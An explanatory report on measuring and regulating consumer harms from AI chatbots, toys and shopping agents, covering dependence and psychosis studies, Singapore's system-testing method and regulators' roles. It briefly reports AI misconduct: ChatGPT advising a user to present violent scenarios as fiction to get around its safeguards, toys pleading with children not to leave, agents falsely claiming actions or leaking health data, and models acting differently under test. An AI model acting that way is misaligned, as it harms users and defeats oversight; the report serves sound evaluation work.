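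Even a perfect count of distressed users wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused their distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to it because it is available at any hour, and some of them may get help. OpenAI's estimates don't include how many people became worse because of ChatGPT's replies, which is the number that matters for consumer safety.

A company can also choose a flattering statistic. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Any emotional dependence is probably concentrated among the heaviest users, so the 2% figure is more useful than the reassuring average. A regulator would also want to know how many teenagers that is and what they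 talk about.

Medical records offer a check from outside the company. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of a medical centre in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. Of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care, 28 (0.013%) had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, and seemed to have brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

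Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the comparison is weak. OpenAI looked for possible symptoms in one week, whatever their cause. The medical centre's figure covers more than three years and counts only patients whose chatbot use had made them worse. It is probably too low, because clinicians had to learn about the chatbot use and record it. It also comes from one site, and patients elsewhere may differ.

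### Experiments

Researchers can test cause and effect by randomly assigning people to different products, as Kirk and colleagues did with the 2,028 adults in their survey. Participants talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to create five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

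In the first session, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with a warm model felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they left the study more interested in AI companionship. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

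The worrying pattern is wanting the AI more while liking it less, as can happen with gambling. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm model to people who discussed politics with a cold one. The pattern isn't a medical diagnosis, and warm models had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations).

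An earlier trial by OpenAI and MIT compared three versions of a chatbot (text, neutral voice and engaging voice) and three types of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the researchers registered their questions in advance and measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use on standard scales. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages over 28 days.

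*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the trial's main paper, reports that heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. But the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and conversation, and participants chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. A government could cite this result as a reason to investigate heavy use, but couldn't calculate a rate of harm from it.

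"Emotional use of AI" is too broad a category to rank as a harm, because some products benefit their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app built to support wellbeing, on students at several institutions over six weeks. Students with the app did better on some positive feelings, such as calm, than a control group.

Trials are poorly suited to studying severe harms. Ethics boards would not let researchers put people at serious risk, and trials usually have too few participants to detect such harms. At the rate that Bergson and colleagues found, a trial with 2,000 mental health patients would have, on average, about 0.25 cases of worsened psychosis. Simulated conversations, such as the more than 50,000 that the non-profit laboratory Transluce ran with versions of AI models, avoid the ethical problem but can't show how often real users come to harm. Governments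 therefore tend to have rates for mild harms and individual stories for severe ones, which makes the two hard to compare.

### A worked example with two harms

One way to compare harms is to multiply the number of people exposed by the rate of harm, then weight the result by severity. Imagine a country with 20 million adults, of whom 10 million use a chatbot every week and 2 million receive mental health care. Its government is deciding whether to deal first with emotional dependence on chatbots or with chatbots that make psychosis worse.

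The population figures and severity weights are invented. Under these weights, one case of worsened psychosis counts as 100 times as bad as one case of dependence. The shares of adults who use AI for emotional support and the rates of dependence come from Kirk and colleagues. The low estimate for psychosis uses the rate from Bergson and colleagues. The high estimate starts from OpenAI's 0.07% and assumes, purely for illustration, that the chatbot makes matters worse for a fifth of those people.

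| Estimate | People exposed | Rate of harm | People harmed | Severity weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, low | 800,000 daily emotional users (4% of adults) | 1 in 23 | 35,000 | 1 | 35,000 |
| Dependence, high | 1.6 million weekly emotional users (8% of adults) | 1 in 11 | 145,000 | 1 | 145,000 |
| Worsened psychosis, low | 2 million people in mental health care | 0.013% | 260 | 100 | 26,000 |
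| Worsened psychosis, high | 10 million weekly chatbot users | 0.014% | 1,400 | 100 | 140,000 |

Dependence scores more than five times as high as psychosis with the high estimate for dependence and the low one for psychosis, but psychosis scores four times as high as dependence with the low estimate for dependence and the high one for psychosis. An official could therefore defend putting either harm first without changing the severity weights.

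The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. The rates cover different periods, from a week to more than three years. People in the trial talked to the AI every weekday, so someone who uses a chatbot once a week may be at less risk. The dependence rates also rely on a comparison with deliberately cold models, which few companies would sell.

Research can't settle the severity weights in the same way. Suppose the government knew that exactly 50,000 people had dependence and 500 had worsened psychosis. People who consider a case of worsened psychosis more than 100 times as bad as a case of dependence would deal with psychosis first, while those with a lower figure would start with dependence. Doctors can describe how each condition affects people's lives, and researchers can survey the public on how the two compare, but elected politicians still have to decide whose comparison counts.

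Multiplication also relies on the moral assumption that enough mild harms add up to a severe one. Many people would reject this when the severe harm is a child's death. Others would point out that governments routinely accept such trade-offs, for example when they set speed limits. It is also debatable whether an adult who knowingly enjoys an intense relationship with a chatbot has been harmed at all.

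A harm with a higher score need not come first. Even if dependence scored higher than psychosis, a government could sensibly start with psychosis if a simple filter could prevent half the cases within a month and nobody yet knew how to reduce dependence.

### Do published priorities follow the evidence?

Most governments' published priorities are based more on scandals and pending bills than on data. Australia's list gave no figures on harm and included a bill already being drafted. The Grok images led to the EU's ban on intimate deepfakes, and lawsuits over deaths helped start the wave of US state laws.

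In Britain, researchers from the government's own institute helped write the study of the warm chatbot trial, published in December 2025. Two months later, ministers announced a change to the law on chatbots that still did not cover dependence. They may have had good reasons, since the trial found no measurable loss of wellbeing.

Fraud has some of the best figures on financial loss, but none of Australia's five streams is about it. The White House framework does include AI-enabled scams. Australia's list includes surveillance pricing, although there is little public evidence of how much it costs consumers. The harm may still be large, because shoppers who can't see what others pay have little to report. Australia's promise to "examine options" is a suitable response if it includes getting pricing data from companies.

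Scandals have some value as evidence, especially since legislatures will never get a randomised trial of chatbots and suicide. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, mostly with the model GPT-4o. These associations don't prove that the chatbot caused any of the deaths, and nobody can calculate a rate from them. But they show how serious the outcome could be, and the lawsuits that follow can uncover company records that no survey would reach.

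Scandals leave out slow or hidden harms, such as a pensioner's gradual withdrawal from her friends. Governments could correct for this by publishing their own version of the table above, with estimates, ranges and severity weights. Critics could then tell whether they disagreed with a minister about the facts or about how much each harm matters.

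## Can an institute test the product a consumer uses?

Complaints, surveys and medical records come in after people have used a product, while testing can come earlier. But institutes mostly test models, and a product built on a safe model can still be unsafe. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”* reports that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to people's searches, runs on the same Gemini models that Google restricts by age in other products. Evaluators who tested only the model would not notice that AI Mode lacks the age limit.

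### How a safe model becomes an unsafe product

A company that builds on someone else's model gives it instructions that set its tone and limits. A toy maker might instruct it to act as a child's best friend. The model's replies may then include pleas for the child to stay, even if they included none when evaluators tested it without those instructions. Some companies also train the model further on their own material. This can erode the developer's safeguards, according to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

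Filters can make a product safer than the model it uses. If the model answers a dangerous question but a filter blocks the answer, the user never sees it. A bad test result for the model therefore doesn't prove that the product is unsafe.

A model's errors can do more harm when it has access to tools. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a paper from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that makes things up. On its own, the model may invent a historical fact, and in a customer service chatbot it may invent a refund policy. An agent that can make payments may send the wrong refund, or claim to have sent one when it hasn't.

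Memory can change a product's behaviour over weeks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the risk that a system infers a user's weakness and then uses it in an unrelated context. A girl might mention once that she has no friends, and the chatbot might bring it up when she asks for help with fractions. A test of separate questions would miss this. It would also miss safeguards that weaken during a long conversation, which is why IMDA recommends adding live probing to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that evaluators normally use.

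The risk also depends on the interface and the user. A toy that speaks in a friendly voice may win a young child's trust more easily than text on a screen. Cheerful advice about skipping lunch may be harmless to most adults but dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports record the version of the system, its environment and how evaluators interacted with it. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a good result applies to the product now on sale.

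### Singapore's method, applied to a homework chatbot

In July 2026 Singapore's institute set out a method, adapted from IMDA's kit, for testing whole systems. Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot for children aged 9 to 14. The chatbot explains problems, searches a library of school textbooks and remembers earlier sessions.

The evaluators first decide which risks matter by asking what the product can do, how each feature could fail, what the safeguards don't cover and what would happen if the safeguards failed. Wrong answers are likely but usually a minor problem. Few children will write about self-harm in the middle of an essay, but a bad reply to one who does could be fatal. IMDA treats crises and effects on minors as more severe, so the evaluators would spend much of their effort on those risks.

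IMDA's kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and prompts that attack the product's safeguards. IMDA chose them as the most common risks businesses face. They don't include emotional dependence, so a companion app could pass every test in the kit even if its users stopped seeing their friends. Evaluators would need to add their own test to detect this.

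Next, the evaluators set up a realistic environment. They use the chatbot as a customer would, through a child's account with every filter switched on. They load earlier sessions into its memory and connect copies of its tools. If the chatbot can email a parent, the copy of the email tool should record the message without sending it, because a test about self-harm could otherwise frighten a real family.

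The test questions should resemble what children type, including misspellings, half-copied exercises and demands for the answer without the explanation. Some should imitate a child trying to make the chatbot misbehave. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. Good examples are scarce, so evaluators often write a small set and have a language model produce variations. Singapore AISI recommends checking these against real users' logs and with experts, who here would include teachers. Children's logs are sensitive, so evaluators should anonymise them early.

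To test for harms that build up slowly, evaluators need whole conversation histories as well as single questions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* proposes varying the order in which an imaginary child reveals things, the gaps between sessions and the memory settings. These tests can show whether the chatbot keeps encouraging a child to confide in it, but establishing that a real child would become dependent takes evidence from people.

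The evaluators then measure both the outcome and the path to it. For a geometry problem, they might check whether the answer is right and whether the chatbot consulted the right textbook page. IMDA notes that an app can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, in which case it may get the next answer wrong. There is often more than one good way to explain a problem, so the evaluators should look for milestones instead of an exact sequence of steps. They should also compare what the chatbot did with what it claimed. If it tells a distressed child that it has alerted a teacher but no alert went out, the child may wait for help that isn't coming.

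Scoring combines simple rules, a second language model and human reviewers. A rule can check whether the answer to a sum is 42. A second language model can rate whether a ten-year-old could follow each of several thousand explanations, but models used this way can be inconsistent, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses of the model they are rating. People are the most reliable reviewers but the slowest. For this chatbot, specialists in child mental health could read every test conversation about self-harm, and teachers could check a sample of the second model's other ratings.

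IMDA advises setting the pass mark before testing, so that nobody can lower it after seeing the scores. For topics such as self-harm, the test should find no failures. For less severe risks, evaluators can compare the chatbot with a human tutor, a rival product or its own previous version. They still need to read the failures, because a chatbot that is 99% accurate could give dangerous answers in the remaining 1% of cases. They should also repeat the tests after any significant change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

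The method's main drawback for consumers is that it fits each test so closely to one product that results are hard to compare between products. A parent choosing between two homework chatbots would want that comparison, and Singapore AISI lists the difficulty as an open problem.

#### What the pilots tested

Singapore has tried this kind of testing on real products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in which 17 organisations that use generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check the content of products for outside users. They mostly relied on questions specific to each product, and found that nobody had the right set ready.

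One of the products was CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that helps people check possible scams. The British firm Advai tested it with 400 attacks from two public collections, along with others, and with 386 more that people wrote specifically for CheckMate. IMDA reports that the tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses particular to the service.

Only five of the 17 applications were for people outside the organisation, and 12 had a person involved in the process. Normally, nobody checks a companion app's replies. The companies had also volunteered, as Singapore Airlines did when it let IMDA and a testing firm examine its search assistant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* covers that exercise. A company that suspects its product is unsafe has less reason to take part.

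Few institutes focus on system testing yet. Their international network, NAAIMES (2026), limited its first best-practice guide to automated evaluations of models. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea have gone further by testing whether agents leak sensitive data during everyday tasks.

### What can a clean test prove?

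Suppose that the evaluators hold 3,000 conversations with the homework chatbot and see no harmful reply. If each conversation has the same probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

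Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If evaluators find no harm in 3,000 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations is 0.1%. A product with 10 million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 harmful ones daily, though the real number may be much lower, or even zero.

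| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful conversations still possible per day, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The first two rows match the top of IMDA's suggested ranges for narrow and wide topics. A chatbot could therefore meet the zero-failure standard on 50 self-harm prompts and still fail on almost 6% of similar ones. IMDA acknowledges that an app that passes may still fail in unusual cases, but it underestimates how many prompts are needed to find rare failures. It says roughly 10,000 prompts can detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure at that rate, and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000.

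The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and in real conversations they often are not. If evaluators write 60 questions and a language model produces 50 versions of each, the 3,000 trials may provide little more information than 60 independent ones, which would put the bound near 5%.

Some users also face more risk than others. If 1% of conversations involve a child in distress, a representative sample of 3,000 includes about 30 such conversations. Even if the product fails in none of those 30, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 10% for the children most likely to come to harm.

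Conversation length also matters. If the evaluators tested 3,000 single replies, the 0.1% bound applies to each reply, so a conversation with 50 replies could have a nearly 5% chance of including a harmful one, even if the risk didn't grow as the conversation went on.

Scoring errors have a similar effect. If the judge detects only half of all harmful replies, 3,000 clean verdicts give an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of harmful replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also cites research indicating that some models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

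Testers who look for faults by asking the hardest questions they can think of will probably see a higher failure rate than ordinary users do. Their results are good evidence that a fault exists, but they don't reliably show how often it occurs.

### What to test when resources are short

Small tests can still be useful, because one failure is enough to show that something is wrong. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by France's institute, INESIA, for evaluators with little time, money or access. INESIA recommends that they first establish what decision the test will inform, who will make it and which results would change it. They should then start with a light test, go deeper if it finds something, and state the test's limitations in their report.

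Australia's institute could use this approach on its small budget. For example, the eSafety Commissioner might be deciding whether to ask a chatbot company for its risk assessment. If the institute held 50 conversations with the chatbot and three produced harmful replies, that would be reason enough to ask. If none did, the commissioner might look at another product first. But 50 conversations without a harmful reply would be far too few for an education minister deciding whether every school should use the chatbot.

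### Independent consumer testers

Some of the most direct tests of AI products for children come from outside government. In May 2026 the US nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, a private body. It plans to work like car crash-test organisations, testing the products children use most and publishing the results for parents. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) puts its annual budget at $20 million. That is more than twice the Australian institute's yearly average, even before converting from US dollars.

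The Youth AI Safety Institute tested Google's AI search features in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, and Android Authority's *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (2026) reports that they analysed over 2,100 AI responses. The features failed all five of the institute's "red lines" for severe harm and received its lowest rating. Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids* says the AI supplied the answers every time a tester pasted in homework. It often responded dangerously in simulated crises, and referred a child to a helpline that no longer exists.

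Google said it couldn't reproduce many of the responses and disputed that the tests reliably measured safety, according to Digital Trends' *Google rejects alarming report that says its Search AI tools are unsafe*. Google has a point about how common the failures are, because 2,600 searches chosen by testers can't show how often real children get a dangerous answer. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* estimates that the search engine handles 14 billion queries a day. But a response that Google can't reproduce may still have appeared, because a language model's answers vary. Recommending a closed helpline is also a fault, even if it happens rarely.

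Publishing the method in detail, including how many times the testers repeated each search, would help settle such disputes. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has argued for this openness, except where details could help people misuse AI.

In an earlier test, Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated the child and teen versions of Gemini "High Risk", a less severe rating than Search received. The difference could come from the added filters or from changes to the models in the ten months between the tests.

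#### AI toys

Tests of AI toys have been much smaller. In 2025 the consumer group US PIRG selected four toys but could test only three, because the fourth couldn't stay online long enough, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers hadn't raised. Two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. In a summary quoted by FlowingData (2025), PIRG says the toys' safeguards vary in quality and can "break down entirely".

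Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) covers three more tests, of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and rates the risk of such toys as unacceptable. The group advises parents to keep them away from children under 5 and to use "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13 (Klein, 2026, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*). Journalists bought and tested five toys, including Miko 3, for NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*.

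By comparison, a search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned over 2,000 results, according to a letter to the FTC published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). Some will be duplicates or toys without AI, but a few tests still can't show what share of AI toys is unsafe. The testers chose popular toys, which makes sense because more children own them.

Many of these toys may share a weakness. In *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa reports that PIRG found more than 20 that ran on ChatGPT, although OpenAI says in its policies that its systems aren't suitable for children. PIRG's researchers built teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and found that major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. A national institute could help by testing the shared model for faults that would affect children, since it might then warn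 the makers of 20 toys after one test, but someone would still have to test each toy's safeguards.

### Who can see what

Consumer testers buy the product or open an account, so they see what a customer sees and need nobody's permission. But they can't inspect the instructions given to the model, the filters or the logs. If an AI toy says something alarming, they can't tell whether the model, a missing filter or the toy maker's instructions caused it, so the company may have to find the fault.

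National institutes usually work by agreement with AI developers, which can give the institutes more time with a model and closer access to it. Most makers of talking toys and companion apps have no such agreement, so an institute may never see the finished product.

According to *Our first priorities* (Fowler, 2026), people had run all of the Youth AI Safety Institute's product tests manually as of the summer of 2026, and the institute was working with technical partners to automate them. Automation would allow many more trials. However, some of the planned tests are for developers to run on their own models, and those tests would leave out the interface, the memory and the other layers that a toy or a homework chatbot adds to its model.

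Independence is a problem for both kinds of tester. The Youth AI Safety Institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Google, whose search features got the lowest rating, competes with Anthropic and OpenAI and was not among the funders named at the launch. Common Sense Media says the institute has full control over its results and its advisory board excludes funders' current employees. The group had also reported risks in ChatGPT and Claude before the launch. A national institute doesn't need industry money, but it may answer to a minister who wants the industry to grow.

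An institute could start testing consumer products without companies' agreement. It could buy ten talking toys, or open child accounts on ten homework chatbots, and follow most of Singapore's steps as a customer. It would need the company's cooperation, or a legal power to demand access, to examine a product's internal filters and instructions.

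## How do institutes and sector regulators divide the work?

An institute that finds a fault in a talking toy can't order the maker to fix it. It has to pass the finding to a body with legal power over the product. That is usually a sector regulator, which is a public authority responsible for one field such as consumer law, privacy, medicines or finance.

Australia's National AI Plan keeps regulators responsible for "identifying, assessing, and addressing potential AI-related harms" in their own fields, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The AI safety institute gives regulators independent advice, and regulators report gaps in the law to the institute. For example, the medicines regulator still decides whether an app that diagnoses skin cancer is safe enough to sell, while the institute can explain how the app's model might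 fail.

The plan separates upstream risks, which come from a model's abilities and how a company builds it, from downstream harms, which people experience when they use a system. The institute does its own technical work on upstream risks. Its role in downstream harms, which include nearly everything that worries consumers, is to monitor them, share information and support other agencies.

This division makes sense because sector regulators already know their fields and have inspectors, lawyers and powers. A medicines regulator, for example, knows how a missed diagnosis can harm a patient. But the rule works only if every harm falls within some regulator's field. An adult can become emotionally dependent on a companion app without having bought a faulty product, heard a false claim or lost any data, so the harm may fall outside every regulator's field. A regulator that noticed the problem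 could report a gap to the institute, but the plan doesn't specify what the institute must do with the report.

### How advice can reach a regulator

The simplest way an institute can help a regulator is to answer technical questions. For example, Australia's eSafety Commissioner might ask whether an ordinary filter would have caught a particular reply to a child. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes this as a future service, information it "will provide". The best-documented request to any institute about a consumer chatbot came from a Canadian minister, not a regulator.

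An institute can also warn a regulator about a danger before complaints arrive. The UK institute gave a similar warning in its letter of November 2026, but to the Prime Minister and about much more capable systems. An institute can warn about a particular incident only if it has heard of it. OpenAI identified the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The company's Chris Lehane admitted that it should have been much faster, and said the review that uncovered the breach had involved 50 petabytes of data.

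In October OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred, but it did not commit to a deadline. Lehane said some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know immediately. Consumer regulators face the same choice. An alert on the first day could protect more children from a faulty toy, but a false alarm could ruin a small company.

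In a shared test, a regulator could choose questions that matter under its law while the institute designs the trial. The best-known joint tests, however, are between institutes. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published an overview of findings from their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). Singapore comes closer to a partnership with a regulator, because the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecoms, has tested companies' AI applications.

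In Singapore, guidance also passed from the regulator to the institute, which adapted its method for testing whole products from the authority's starter kit. In Australia, the institute's first report became advice for businesses through the National AI Centre, which has no enforcement role. The EU AI Office helps write codes of practice, but it is itself a regulator.

Staff can also move between organisations. An institute evaluator who spends six months at a privacy regulator learns what investigators need to prove, and teaches colleagues there to read test reports. The UK government announced a similar collaboration with a ministry in February 2025, when it said its institute would run a criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office. The team's work would include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

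Formal agreements between institutes and regulators could settle in advance who may see a result and how quickly the institute must answer. Australia's institute has agreements with frontier AI companies, but its description of its work mentions none with a regulator. Singapore's government signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 that covers model evaluation, testing standards and responses to incidents. These agreements help governments learn about models, but they don't settle whether a consumer regulator may see what the government has learned.

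### Canada's review of OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old fatally shot eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police, and she had then used a second account.

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. They banned the user but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

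Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early March. Afterwards he said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice (Global News, *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting*, 2026). Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the national police, report on new systems for identifying dangerous users and review cases the company had flagged earlier.

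The institute's access to information then became uncertain. On 10 April, Solomon said it had all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April, he said the process wasn't finished and the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, a Canadian Press story. The negotiation included sensitive information about algorithms.

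On 25 September Solomon's office said the review was ongoing (Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). More than six months had passed since the minister announced his request. His office credited OpenAI with several improvements but said it was too early to call them sufficient.

A normal model test would be a poor way to study OpenAI's decision not to call the police, which Marc Miller, the minister responsible for a planned online harms bill, called "fundamentally a human error". To judge that decision, the institute would need the company's written threshold for calling the police, a sample of past cases and some idea of how reviewers applied the threshold to them. Only OpenAI holds this information, so the negotiations over access mattered a great deal.

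But some of the alleged failures concern the chatbot itself. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed violent scenarios with the shooter and advised her to present them as fiction to get around its safeguards. Solomon's office said he hadn't known about those conversations. An institute could use an ordinary account to test whether ChatGPT still gives such advice.

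Solomon also said in April that the government had to see the information before it could regulate. Learning the facts before writing a law makes sense, but it gives the company under review some influence over the timetable, because a slow negotiation delays the evidence ministers are waiting for. The government had not yet decided whether its online harms bill would cover chatbots.

Canada's federal and provincial privacy regulators opened a joint investigation into OpenAI in May 2023, after a complaint that the company had used personal information without consent, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*. In findings published on 6 May 2026, the regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law by scraping large amounts of data without adequate safeguards, failing to get valid consent and telling people too little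 about how it used their information.

The regulators could reach and publish a legal conclusion, which the institute can't do. But they took three years, and the models they examined, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were several generations old by the time they finished. A technical body might have shortened the work, for example by explaining early how companies can remove personal information from training data. The two Canadian efforts dealt with different questions, so comparing them is weak evidence of which kind of body works faster.

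### Forums for regulators and institutes

A single AI product can concern several regulators, so some countries have created groups in which regulators coordinate. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum dates from 2020. In March 2022, four Australian regulators turned their existing cooperation into the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG). Its members are the consumer and competition regulator (ACCC), the privacy regulator (OAIC), the communications regulator and the eSafety Commissioner.

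Other countries have organized this work around the institute. Japan has a council of ministries for its institute's work. India has a hub in its technology ministry, with universities and research bodies as the spokes. The US institute chaired a group of federal agencies set up in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks.

| Arrangement | Main participants | Is the institute included? | Output closest to consumers |
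|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulators' forum | Competition, privacy, communications and financial regulators | Not a member | A pilot service from 2024 that gave companies joint answers on AI and other digital products |
| Australian regulators' forum | Consumer, privacy, communications and online safety regulators | Not a member | Papers on AI, including how each member's law applies |
| Japan's council | Ministries and government agencies | Yes | The institute's voluntary guide to evaluating AI safety |
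| India's hub and spokes | Technology ministry, universities and research bodies | It is the network itself | Research on tools such as deepfake detection |
| US testing group | Defence, energy, homeland security and health research bodies | Yes, as chair | None intended; its subjects are national security risks |

The British and Australian forums bring together the regulators that matter to consumers, but do not include each country's AI safety institute. The American group included the institute but not the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. So none of the three arrangements puts the people who test models in regular contact with the people who can penalise a company for a misleading chatbot, though they may meet in other ways.

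The forums' output also reaches consumers only indirectly. The British pilot helped companies planning a product launch to comply with several sets of rules, which could spare their customers some harm. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists DP-REG's papers among Australian regulators' published guidance on AI. A paper on how four laws apply to chatbots helps lawyers more than it helps parents with a complaint.

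DP-REG would be an obvious place for Australia's institute to start. The institute could attend as an observer and explain one new type of product at each meeting, and the regulators could tell it about complaints they don't understand.

### One purchase under Australian law

Suppose a mother in Brisbane asks a shopping agent to buy a bicycle helmet for her six-year-old son. The agent orders an adult helmet and tells the shop that her son has epilepsy, which she mentioned in an earlier chat. The shop uses what it has learned about her to charge her A$95 for a helmet that other customers see for A$80. She notices the wrong size, but not the disclosure or the higher price.

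#### The wrong helmet

The ACCC and the state consumer agencies share responsibility for Australian consumer law. The ACCC generally pursues conduct that affects many people and doesn't settle individual disputes. The mother would therefore start with the shop and the agent's maker, then go to Queensland's Office of Fair Trading, which can help the two sides negotiate. If that failed, she could take a small claim to the state's civil tribunal.

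Her claim against the shop may be weak. If the shop described the helmet accurately and delivered the one the agent ordered, it has done what it promised. She may have a better claim against the maker of the agent, since businesses must provide services to consumers with due care and skill. Treasury's finding that consumer law already covers AI products helps her, but she still has to show what went wrong.

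The institute could help with that problem by giving the agent the same request 200 times, using copies of several shops' pages. If the agent chose an adult helmet in 40 of those runs, spread across the shops, the fault would probably lie with the agent. If it made the mistake only on this shop's page, investigators would look there for a misleading label or hidden text written to trick agents.

#### The child's epilepsy

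The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) handles the disclosure. Australian privacy law treats health information as sensitive and restricts what organisations may do with it. The regulator would ask whether the mother had agreed to this use of her chats and what the company had done to prevent it.

The Privacy Act leaves a large gap, however, because it exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, though generally not those that trade in personal information. A start-up that makes shopping agents or a small bicycle shop might be exempt, and the mother couldn't easily find out the turnover of either.

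Testing an agent for leaks is similar to work the institute already does. Australia has contributed to joint tests with other countries of agents' risks, including data leaks and fraud. For this agent, evaluators could open 50 accounts and mention a different invented illness in each. They could then have the agent shop from each account and count how many of the illnesses appeared in its messages to shops. Because each illness is invented and used in only one account, the test would expose no real patient, and any illness found in a shop's records could be traced to its account.

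#### The higher price

No single body clearly covers the price. The ACCC could act if the shop had advertised one price for everybody, or called A$95 its lowest price when it wasn't. If the shop made no such claim, charging one customer more than another isn't unlawful in itself. Andrew Leigh's review of options on surveillance pricing could change this.

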